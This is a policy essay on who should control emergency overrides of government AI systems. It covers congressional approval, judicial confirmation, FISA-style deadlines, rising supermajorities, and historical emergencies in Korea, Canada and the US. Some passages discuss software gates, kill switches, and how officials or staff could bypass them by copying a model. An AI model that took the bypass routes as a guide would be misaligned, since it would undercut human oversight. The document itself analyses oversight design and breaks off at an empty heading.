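Someone with the authority to shut down an AI system can sometimes use it to get a restriction lifted, even without the authority to order that directly. Suppose a developer forbids mass surveillance and officials want the ban lifted. They can threaten to shut down the developer's other products until it agrees. The threat is strongest if the shutdown would harm the developer far more than the concession would and the same officials decide when the shutdown ends.

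The June order met both conditions. It shut down a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Lutnick controlled its return. The concessions Anthropic published added safeguards and government testing but did not change its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so officials obtained tighter restrictions from the shutdown rather than looser ones.

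Hegseth's ultimatum in February is a closer example, because he wanted Anthropic to drop its limits. The company might have found it much harder to refuse if he could have threatened its commercial models as well as its government work. Since June, every developer has known that the government may be able to make such a threat.

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, discussed this power in an October interview. By then he was also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with AI laboratories. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael agreed export controls were an appropriate way to do so. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. This is hard to reconcile with the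 account of Axios's source at Anthropic, who said the deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. The company's final refusal may have come after the deadline.

Michael's remarks are good evidence that a senior official regards a stop power as a means of discipline. They are weaker evidence that he would use it to force a release, since in his example the government wanted a model withdrawn for safety reasons. Whether he would do so depends largely on what he counts as cooperation. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarises his position as a vow to check companies that don't cooperate with the government. Michael had earlier pressed Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, so a developer could reasonably fear that refusing that term would count as a failure to cooperate. After the June order, a person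 familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House", so officials may not even have to make the threat.

Lieu's bill would reduce this danger by requiring a covered incident, but its wording could still be misused. Under the bill, a loss of control can include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. If a model refuses an official's order to search phone records, a government lawyer might argue that the refusal counts as a loss of control. The developer could answer that it intended the refusal and that Congress had rogue AI in mind. The developer would probably win eventually, but its model might be offline in the meantime.

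Congress could close this loophole by stating that a refusal does not count as an incident. It could also bar officials from setting restart conditions unrelated to the original danger, and make each order lapse after a few days unless a body outside the executive renewed it. A frightened company might still give in to pressure in a private phone call, so it would need a safe way to report such calls.

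### The shutdown authority and the 72-hour search

Suppose the agencies' shared system runs on the developer's servers, the developer has refused the search, and a law like Lieu's is in force. The president's office asks the secretary of homeland security, whom the president can dismiss, to treat the refusal as a loss of control. The secretary then threatens to shut down the developer's models everywhere. If the company still refuses and petitions immediately after the order, the secretary can leave the petition unanswered for five days, two days longer than the search is supposed to last, though a court might step in sooner. If the company gives in after six hours, the office has used a law that only authorizes shutdowns to make the company allow the search.

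The same law would do little for residents once the search had begun. The system would be doing what its operator had asked, so there would probably be no covered incident. Even if there were one, the secretary would be unlikely to rule against the president.

An authority that the president could not dismiss would have a better chance of ending the search. It should avoid shutting down the whole system, because repair crews and hospitals in the three regions without electricity might be relying on it. It could order engineers to close the connection to the phone and payment records, and forbid anyone to reopen it without the authority's consent. It would only have to find out whether the system was searching people's records without warrants, which it could do from the logs within minutes. It would not have to find out whether a cyberattack had taken place.

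## Override held or approved by the legislature

In the United States, Congress has a better claim to the override than an official appointed by the president, because the president cannot dismiss Congress and Congress makes the laws that an override would suspend. However, Congress has several hundred members and often takes months to pass a law, so it will struggle to decide anything during a power failure. Legislators can get around this by voting before the emergency, by letting an official act and report to them, or by making the official's decision lapse unless they renew it.

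### Approval before deployment

O'Keefe wants Congress to list "Protected Use Cases", government functions in which misused AI could threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would do little good. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A statute would ban AI from these functions unless Congress first voted to allow it, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bans the use of regular military forces for domestic law enforcement without express authority.

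To use a particular system, the executive would send Congress a report on the system's models, safeguards, test results, and intended users and uses. Congress could demand changes, add an expiry date, or make the approval void if any safeguard is broken. It would then pass an ordinary law permitting only that system, leaving the ban on all others in place. The law could also let engineers fix security flaws but forbid them to adapt the system to a riskier use.

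Systems that Congress considers unlikely to endanger liberty, such as narrow AI built for limited tasks, would need no individual vote, nor would systems still in development and testing. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe sets out no emergency exception, so a release would require a new law unless Congress had already written an exception into its approval. Congress might, for example, let investigators search phone locations within a few kilometres of a damaged substation for one day. The penalties would give an administrator a personal reason to refuse a wider search. But a president can pardon federal crimes, and could promise the administrator a pardon when asking for that search.

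One objection is that requiring Congress's approval could cripple the government, because Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable but thinks automating the executive without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous. Early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. O'Keefe would give Congress a research office with separate majority and minority staff, some shared experts, and secure computers for examining classified systems.

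This answers the complaint about expertise better than the one about gridlock, since good advice doesn't produce a majority. O'Keefe admits that the new office is unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber". The ban itself does more to answer the complaint about gridlock, because if Congress can't agree, human officials keep doing the work. That is slower, but it keeps the people who might refuse an unlawful order. This fallback will get worse as agencies lose staff who know how to do the work without AI. Agencies might also avoid a vote by calling a system narrow, or by running a "test" on real people's records.

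### A waiver reported to Congress

Officials can act sooner if they are allowed to lift a restriction themselves and tell the legislature afterwards. U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed such a rule in March 2026 in S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The bill would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". It would also prohibit the Department from using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision.

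Under the bill, the secretary of defense could waive only the ban on autonomous weapons. The Defense Department could not use AI to launch a nuclear weapon or track residents en masse even in a declared emergency, so a president who wanted to do either would have to ask Congress to change the law. The bill covers only that department, so the FBI could still use AI for mass tracking if other laws allowed it.

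The waiver clause is much stricter than the one in Directive 3000.09. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, which makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't protect against a secretary who does whatever the president asks. A waiver lasts up to a year, and the secretary may renew it for up to a year. The bill is unclear on whether the secretary can keep renewing a waiver indefinitely.

The secretary must also certify in writing to the congressional defence committees that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver. The certification must also state that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing an equivalent job under equivalent conditions. Measuring both error rates takes time, so in a sudden emergency this standard would favour weapons that the department had already tested.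 It also covers malfunction but not abuse, so a weapon that reliably killed whomever an unscrupulous commander chose would meet it.

The secretary must send Congress the certification within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, and report again within five days of any substantial modification. The notice must give the reasons, the test results, the expected duration, the time and area of use, and the procedure for switching the weapon off. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. Neither a waiver nor a modification needs Congress's approval, so members who object would need to pass a law, which the president could veto.

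S. 4113 also requires all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the January 25, 2023, version of Directive 3000.09. The secretary therefore could not loosen the rule by rewriting the directive, whereas the any-lawful-use contracts appear to allow that.

In June, Representative Tom Barrett offered a looser version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would let the secretary waive its ban on offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons whenever an "imminent threat" to national security required it. Barrett kept the five-day notice but left out the error test, the one-year limit and the bar on delegation.

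Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would normally require notice before the department acts. The secretary would designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems, and certain analysis of people in the United States. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing, after testing and legal review.

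The secretary would then notify the Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours after deployment and explain why the delay was necessary. The written approval, testing and legal review would still be required before deployment. The duty to notify applies to the first deployment of a *category* of application, so once the department had reported one system for analysing people within the country, it might not have to report the next.

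The summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), also describes bans on domestic surveillance of Americans and on most autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions such as missile interception. If the secretary wanted a specific weapon that no exception covered, Congress could approve it for three years by joint resolution under expedited procedures. This resembles O'Keefe's scheme but limits how long Congress can delay a vote.

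Notice helps only if legislators can understand what they are told and act on it. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on President Bush's secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it, because secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued. The security-cleared experts O'Keefe proposes would have helped Rockefeller understand the programme but would not have enabled him to stop it.

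### What the annual defence acts require

Congress has already enacted a weaker reporting rule in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). Section 1061 gives the department 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees that it has waived Directive 3000.09, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must be written and unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must give the reason for the waiver, the technology it covers and its expected duration.

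Earlier acts fill some of the gaps. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the defence committees should learn of the revision that President Trump ordered in June even if the public doesn't. The fiscal 2025 act requires the department to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including those that received a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues note that section 1061 does not require an update if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They would require one, along with regular reports on waivers that have no end date.

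For fiscal 2027, the Senate committee proposed much more detailed rules. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene in or stop an autonomous system's actions. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It doesn't directly address the existing waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether that waiver would remain in effect.

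The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a section that would give the Pentagon a year to update the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The section would require procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force, but would leave most of the details to the department.

The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its research provisions include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The committee drafts show what each side wanted in the summer, but negotiators often cut or rewrite their provisions before the final vote.

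### Ackerman's rising majorities

Under all these reporting rules, an override stays in force if Congress does nothing. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the opposite in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and consider the matter. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent, the next two months 70 percent, and any extension after that 80 percent.

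Ackerman expects almost everyone to support emergency powers just after an attack, so an ordinary majority is a weak check. Under his proposal, a smaller and smaller minority can end the powers as the panic fades, so a president who wants to keep them must persuade the opposition. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so they could get the information they need before voting. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rising vote threshold, in which an emergency lasts 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and every later extension requires 60 percent.

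Suppose a release lets American agencies search phone-location records without individual warrants. If both chambers had to reach Ackerman's thresholds, counted against all seats, and the executive had one week to act alone, the schedule would look like this:

| Period of the release | Support needed | House (435 seats) | Senate (100 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None | None |
| Next two months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
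| Following two months | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Following two months | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Each later two months | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

The software could enforce this by ending the agencies' access after each period unless officers of both chambers certified the vote. Engineers then wouldn't have to decide whether the emergency was real.

The history of the Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance powers after September 11, suggests that the later thresholds would matter. In October 2001, the House passed it by 357 votes to 66, enough to meet even the 80 percent threshold. In December 2005, the House voted 251 to 174 to renew the act's expiring powers, short of 60 percent of the seats. Those votes were on legislation, not an emergency declaration, but they show the decline in support that Ackerman's schedule relies on.

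The schedule is much too slow for many AI overrides, because a system could search the whole country's records in the week before the first vote. Legislators could shorten the first period to twelve hours, or require a larger majority for a broader search from the start. Voting so early is also risky, because members would be at their most frightened and would know little beyond what the president's office had told them.

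The law would also have to stop a president from declaring a new emergency each time the old one expired. It could treat a second release based on the same events as a renewal, which would require the higher majority. In the United States, a later Congress can repeal a statute by an ordinary majority if the president agrees, so the 80 percent rule would be secure only in the Constitution. Ackerman thought a statute was still worthwhile because an amendment is so hard to pass.

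### South Korea in December 2024

A legislature can act within hours if it has to. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Around 11 p.m., a military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members, then 151 of 300, demands it.

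Police blocked the gates of the Assembly. Some members got past them, and others, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the perimeter fence. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members in the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it.

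This is strong evidence against the claim that legislatures are always too slow for an emergency, but the conditions were favourable. One chamber could decide, opposition parties held 192 seats, and the president had no veto. Yoon had also announced what he was doing, and legislators can't vote down something they haven't heard of, such as a new database connection.

Human hesitation helped too. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had ordered the military to drag members out of the chamber. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. If an obedient AI system had controlled the gates and directed the security forces, fewer people would have been able to hesitate.

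The court also found that the defence minister had told a military intelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, so that the military could arrest them if necessary. The commander had to ask the national intelligence service for help. A system that could search everyone's phone locations would have found all 14 in minutes, perhaps before enough members had reached the chamber.

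### Ending an emergency against a president's will

American law makes it much harder for the legislature to end an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use emergency powers contained in many other statutes. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president.

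The Supreme Court made that procedure untenable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House alone had voted to reverse their decision. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1985, Congress therefore amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

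In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59–41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. On March 26, the House voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency therefore remained in force 39 days after it was declared, although majorities in both chambers had voted to end it.

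Under the law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which doesn't require a vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Congress would have the same problem if it let the president release an AI system and reserved the right to end the release by resolution. A president could keep the system searching with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Chadha is much less of an obstacle to a law that closes access unless Congress approves it. The president could veto the approval, but a veto would leave the restriction in place. Several bills to reform the National Emergencies Act use this approach, ending a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approves it.

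If Congress doesn't vote on a stop override, whether the halt lapses or continues should depend on who ordered it and why. If it lapses, deadlock in Congress could allow a dangerous system to restart. If it continues indefinitely, a president could disable a system that courts or opposition legislators rely on.

### When the majority supports the president

A legislature has more legitimacy than any other single holder because it includes the government's opponents as well as its supporters and usually debates in public. But a simple majority may consist entirely of the president's allies. The risk is greater in parliamentary systems, where the government normally holds office because a majority supports it. If a prime minister's party can approve every release, the vote may do little more than record who was responsible.

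Requiring a larger majority helps, although much depends on whether it is a share of votes cast or of all seats. In March 1933, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The police had arrested many Communist and some Social Democratic members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. The votes in favour were almost 83 percent of those cast but only about 69 percent of the 647 seats. An 80 percent rule would therefore have blocked the act only if it counted all seats, because arresting opponents makes a majority of votes cast easier to reach.

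Hungary is a less violent example. In March 2020, its parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. The 137 votes represented about 69 percent of all 199 seats. Under Ackerman's schedule, the governing bloc could have kept the powers for four or five months before needing opposition votes. The schedule does not help if one party has 80 percent of the seats, or if members fear prosecution for voting against the government.

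Another protection is to let a minority halt a release. Germany's parliament must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A similar rule could let a quarter or a third of legislators suspend an AI search until the full chamber votes. An opposition party could abuse this to obstruct a real investigation, so the suspension would need to be short and let ordinary warrant-based searches continue.

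A legislature is also harder to capture because someone who wants an unlawful release has to win over or intimidate far more people than if a minister or chief executive held the override. One of the legislators will probably reveal the attempt. This advantage shrinks if the law lets a few leaders act for the whole legislature in an emergency. Germany's constitution provides a small emergency committee for when parliament cannot meet, but someone trying to control the committee would have fewer people to threaten.

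### The legislature and the 72-hour search

Suppose Congress has approved the agencies' shared system under O'Keefe's scheme but has not authorised nationwide searches. The president's office would need a new law within hours. After September 11, Congress took three days to authorise military force, even though the electricity was on and there was almost no opposition. A vote that took as long here would come as the 72 hours ran out. In practice, the ban would block the nationwide search, and investigators would have to rely on warrants and any narrow emergency search that Congress had already approved.

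If the law instead allowed the president's office to act first and report afterward, the reporting deadline would determine whether Congress could do anything useful. A 48-hour deadline like Gillibrand's would leave members one day to react before the search was due to end. With Slotkin's five days, they would hear about it two days after that, and with the 30 days in current law, almost four weeks after. The software could notify leaders of both parties as soon as anyone connected the phone records. O'Keefe similarly suggests that other AI systems could automate reports to Congress.

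A rule that ended access after twelve hours unless Congress voted to extend it would work better than any of these reporting deadlines. If the power company discovered in the tenth hour that a faulty transformer had caused the failure, members would know before they voted. But the president's office could copy the records in the first hour, so it should be allowed only the narrow search around the damaged substations until Congress approved more.

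Even that search should exclude legislators' phones. Otherwise, officials could use it to find members near the substations and detain them before they reached the chamber. Excluding the phones would require a list of them, and because that list is sensitive, the legislature's own staff should keep it and update the filter.

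## Override approved or reviewed by courts

A judge can answer an emergency request at any hour, without waiting for a legislature to assemble. Courts could take part in an override in three ways. A judge might have to approve the override before it takes effect. The law might let officials act first but end the override unless a judge confirms it within hours or days. Or a court might rule only afterwards, if someone complains that the override was unlawful.

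A stop override usually needs only a court's confirmation afterwards. An engineer who sees a system misdirecting ambulances shouldn't have to phone a judge before halting it, and the judge can decide the next day whether the halt should continue. A release override needs an earlier decision, because officials keep whatever they learn from it.

The 2026 bills by Senators Slotkin and Gillibrand and Representative Lieu all leave the first decision to executive officials, though Lieu's would let the D.C. Circuit review a shutdown order afterwards. Surveillance law provides the closest working model for involving a judge earlier.

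### Seven days to persuade a judge

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the American government to get an order from a special court before it monitors a suspected foreign agent's communications inside the country. *Issuance of order*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains this part of the act, requires the judge to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, each place or line the government wants to monitor. The order must describe the target, the type of information sought, and the method and period of monitoring.

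In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the surveillance before getting a court order. The attorney general must reasonably determine that the situation cannot wait for an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general or a delegate must inform one of the court's judges at the same time. The government must then apply for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when a judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

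If the judge refuses, nobody may use the information as evidence or disclose it in any proceeding before a court, an agency or a legislative committee. Officials also need an American's consent to use or disclose information about that person in any other way. The attorney general can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The attorney general also checks whether officials are obeying these rules.

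The act also has a clause for foreigners whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad and who then enter the United States. The head of the agency may continue the monitoring for up to 72 hours if a lapse would threaten somebody's life or safety. This clause is stricter about what happens afterwards. If no emergency authorisation or court order follows, the agency may not keep the information, again unless the attorney general finds a threat to life or safety.

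Much of this would work well for an AI override. Officials don't have to wait, a judge knows about the surveillance from the start, and the government must soon put its case in writing. But seven days is more than twice as long as the search in the 72-hour case. The attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, starts the surveillance, grants the exceptions and enforces the ban. The ban also works best against prosecutors, who need evidence they can use in court. It would do less to stop a president who only wants to know where opposition politicians met last night.

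FISA also protects companies and their staff from lawsuits for complying with an emergency request. This is fair to an engineer who cannot check the attorney general's claims, but it removes one reason to hesitate. A law on AI overrides could withhold this protection until a judge has confirmed receiving notice of the release.

### What a high approval rate means

The court's figures differ greatly depending on whether one counts final applications or drafts. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and that the court approved them all, modifying the orders in eight. However, the government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and often revises or withdraws it after hearing the court's concerns. The courts' own count starts with these drafts. Of 257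 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

A critic can read the high approval rate in the first set of figures as proof that the judges approve whatever they receive. A defender can reply that the government drops or repairs its weak applications before the final count, so a high rate may mean its lawyers take the judges seriously. The second set supports the defender, since the court changed or refused about 39 percent of the proposals. But the department doesn't report how important the changes were, and some may have been minor.

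A judge who reads an application closely can still approve one that leaves out important facts. Judges approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. In 2024, Congress told the attorney general to set procedures for checking that applications targeting Americans are accurate and complete.

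An emergency also leaves little time for a week of questions and redrafting, so the 2025 figures may be a poor guide to how judges would handle a sudden override. The public can't easily check how judges handle emergencies. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' page for its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists the report's required contents, which include applications granted, modified and denied but have no separate entry for emergency authorisations. A law on AI overrides should require a separate entry that shows how often a judge refused after officials had already begun, because that would be the most informative number.

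### Fifty-five days for the steel mills

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before a national strike was due to begin. The companies sued. The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) recounts that the government argued even a brief strike would endanger the nation, and dismissed one statutory procedure for seizing property as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A district judge ordered an end to the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3 and heard it on May 12. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, it ruled that Truman had acted without legal authority.

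The ruling could undo the seizure because Sawyer still held the mills. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*, the mills went back to their owners, and the workers then struck for nearly eight weeks. American forces kept fighting in Korea throughout the strike, so the government seems to have exaggerated the danger of a brief strike.

While it considered the case, the U.S. Supreme Court issued an interim order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952) that let the government keep the mills but forbade Sawyer to change any term or condition of employment. A court faced with a disputed AI search could issue a similar order within a day or two, letting engineers finish the search but forbidding anyone to open the results until it had ruled.

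### Four years for a nine-day emergency

Canada's courts have taken much longer to review the government's first use of the Emergencies Act. In early 2022, truckers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency on February 14. The next day it banned certain assemblies and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved and report them to the police or the intelligence service. Banks froze about 257 accounts. The government revoked the declaration on February 23.

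The first challenger went to court on February 17, but the court did not hear a request to suspend the measures until February 25, two days after they had ended. In the Federal Court's *Jost v. Governor in Council* (2024), Justice Richard Mosley accepted that the case was moot but heard it anyway. He ruled that the government had exceeded its powers under the act and violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) upheld those conclusions on January 16, 2026, almost four years after the government declared the emergency.

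Even that isn't final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due through May 2027, so the final decision will come more than five years after the emergency began.

By the time of the first ruling, the banks had already unfrozen all the accounts, and the judge could not undo their disclosures to the police. He could declare the measures unlawful and award legal costs to two protesters. The rulings could also guide the next government. The appeal judges suggested several ways to make the bank order less intrusive, including requiring authorisation before anyone shared financial information, letting people challenge what the banks did, and banning the use of the information to investigate or prosecute without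 a court's permission. An AI override law could include all of these safeguards.

Courts seem to move faster when the harm is ongoing and somebody is pressing them to end it. During the same Canadian protests, an Ontario court ordered an end to the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, a major crossing to the United States, five days after it began, and police cleared the bridge within two more days. Anthropic obtained its injunction in March 2026, 17 days after suing. Even these court actions were too slow for a search that ends in three days.

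People must also know about an override to challenge it. The Canadian measures were public, and people whose accounts the banks had frozen could easily show that the order affected them. Courts refused to hear a nurse who had joined the protests but whose account wasn't frozen, though they did hear two civil liberties groups on public-interest grounds. US law is stricter about who can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it couldn't prove that the government would monitor them. A law on AI overrides could let designated organisations sue without such proof, and require officials to tell people about a search once it was safe to do so.

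### Deference to officials

Judges have some advantages as override holders. American federal judges serve for life, so a president can't dismiss them for refusing a request. Judges usually have to explain their decisions in writing, which lets a higher court find mistakes. They also normally hear both sides, while an agency head deciding on a waiver may hear only from people who want it.

Still, judges have often been reluctant to contradict a government in an emergency. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the Canadian appeal ruling, says that "reflexive deference has been the norm" in common-law courts. It recalls the dissent in *Liversidge v. Anderson*, a British case from 1941. A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" they were dangerous, and the majority held that he didn't have to give a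 court his reasons.

The Canadian judges read similar words very differently. The original bill would have let the government declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed, but the final act requires a belief on "reasonable grounds". The appeal judges accepted that ministers deserve a lot of deference when they choose whether to declare an emergency, but gave them much less on whether the conditions in the act existed. An override law that sets factual conditions, such as evidence of deliberate damage to the power grid, would give judges more to examine than one that mentions only "national security".

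The Canadian government objects that this lets judges replace ministers' decisions with their own. It told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The worry about hindsight is fair for some of the evidence, since the challengers relied partly on testimony that a public inquiry collected months later. But some of the most damaging evidence already existed when ministers decided. The head of the national police had written in an email that the police had not yet exhausted the available tools, but she wasn't able to present this view at a crucial meeting the day before the declaration. A judge on call that night could have asked for her opinion.

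A judge could still have reached the wrong conclusion. Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry, heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers, and found that the situation did meet the threshold for an emergency. If experienced judges disagree after months of study, we shouldn't expect one judge to be very certain in the first hour.

### Secret evidence, enforcement and appointments

In an emergency hearing, the judge usually hears only from the government, because the target can't attend without learning about the surveillance. From 2006, the surveillance court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, a federal appeals court that had also heard from the programme's opponents held that the statute did not authorise it. This is probably the best evidence that a judge's approval can fail to stop mass surveillance. A lawyer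 with a security clearance could argue against each release, and the surveillance court can already appoint outside advisers. But the lawyer would need to be on call too, and couldn't ask the people under surveillance whether the government's facts were true.

Courts also rely on the executive to obey their orders. In 1861, Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to produce John Merryman, a suspected Confederate supporter, and the commander refused because President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the right to challenge detention. Truman, by contrast, gave up the seized steel mills within hours of losing in the Supreme Court. Software could make a court less dependent on a president's goodwill if an AI system could open a database only after a judge had approved the request. A judge's refusal would then take effect without anyone having to enforce it. The president's staff could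 still copy the model onto other servers and remove the check, but they would have to break the law openly enough for several engineers to notice.

A president could try to fill the court with allies instead. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges*, the chief justice alone chooses the surveillance court's 11 judges from sitting district judges, who must come from at least seven judicial circuits. This keeps the president from picking a judge for a particular request. However, presidents appoint the district judges with the Senate's consent, and a partisan chief justice could choose mainly from one party's appointees. Drawing the judges by lot would be safer. Like FISA, the law should also prevent the government from taking a refused request to a second judge.

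Judges are vulnerable to threats. In the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Robert Conrad, listed threats of impeachment and physical harm against judges among the courts' most urgent problems. Assigning judges by an unpredictable rota would make it harder to pressure the right one beforehand. The rota wouldn't help much if everyone learned the judge's name as soon as the request arrived, so the court could keep the name secret until the override ended.

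### What an on-call judge would need

FISA now requires at least three of the 11 judges to live within 20 miles of Washington, which makes it easier to reach one quickly. A court for AI overrides would need a judge on duty at all times, with a deputy in another region. Both would need backup power and a secure connection that works without the public phone network. Conrad's report mentions "relentless cyberattacks" on the courts' systems, so judges should approve overrides on a device separate from the courts' ordinary network.

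The request should tell the judge at least:

- who is asking, and which named official takes responsibility for the facts;
- which restriction the release would lift, for which records, in what area and for how long;
- what evidence there is for the emergency, including any evidence against it;
- why ordinary warrants would be too slow;
- who will receive the results, and how officials will delete them if the judge later finds the search unjustified.

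The judge should verify some of the requester's claims independently. A call to the power company might reveal that its engineers suspect a faulty transformer. The judge should also see the original intelligence reports, because a summary from the agencies' shared AI could repeat the government's mistakes or leave out its doubts. Any AI model the judge uses to read the reports should run on the court's own machines.

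Few judges could tell whether a technical request is for a database connection or for new training that would permanently remove the warrant rule. An engineer who works for the court should explain what the release would unlock and confirm that the change is reversible. The judge could then approve the exact request with a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the request. The system would check the signature before opening the records and close them automatically at the time the judge set. Copies of the search logs would go straight to the court.

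The judge also needs the power to grant less than the government requests. A judge who can only accept or reject the whole request may accept too much for fear of blocking a real investigation. Short written reasons, even half a page, would help whoever decides on an extension. Under FISA, the judge who issued the original order for surveillance of an American generally decides on extensions too, which saves time and makes it harder for the government to change its account unnoticed. For an AI release, a second judge should probably join the first in deciding on extensions, since the first may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

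### The first hour of the 72-hour search

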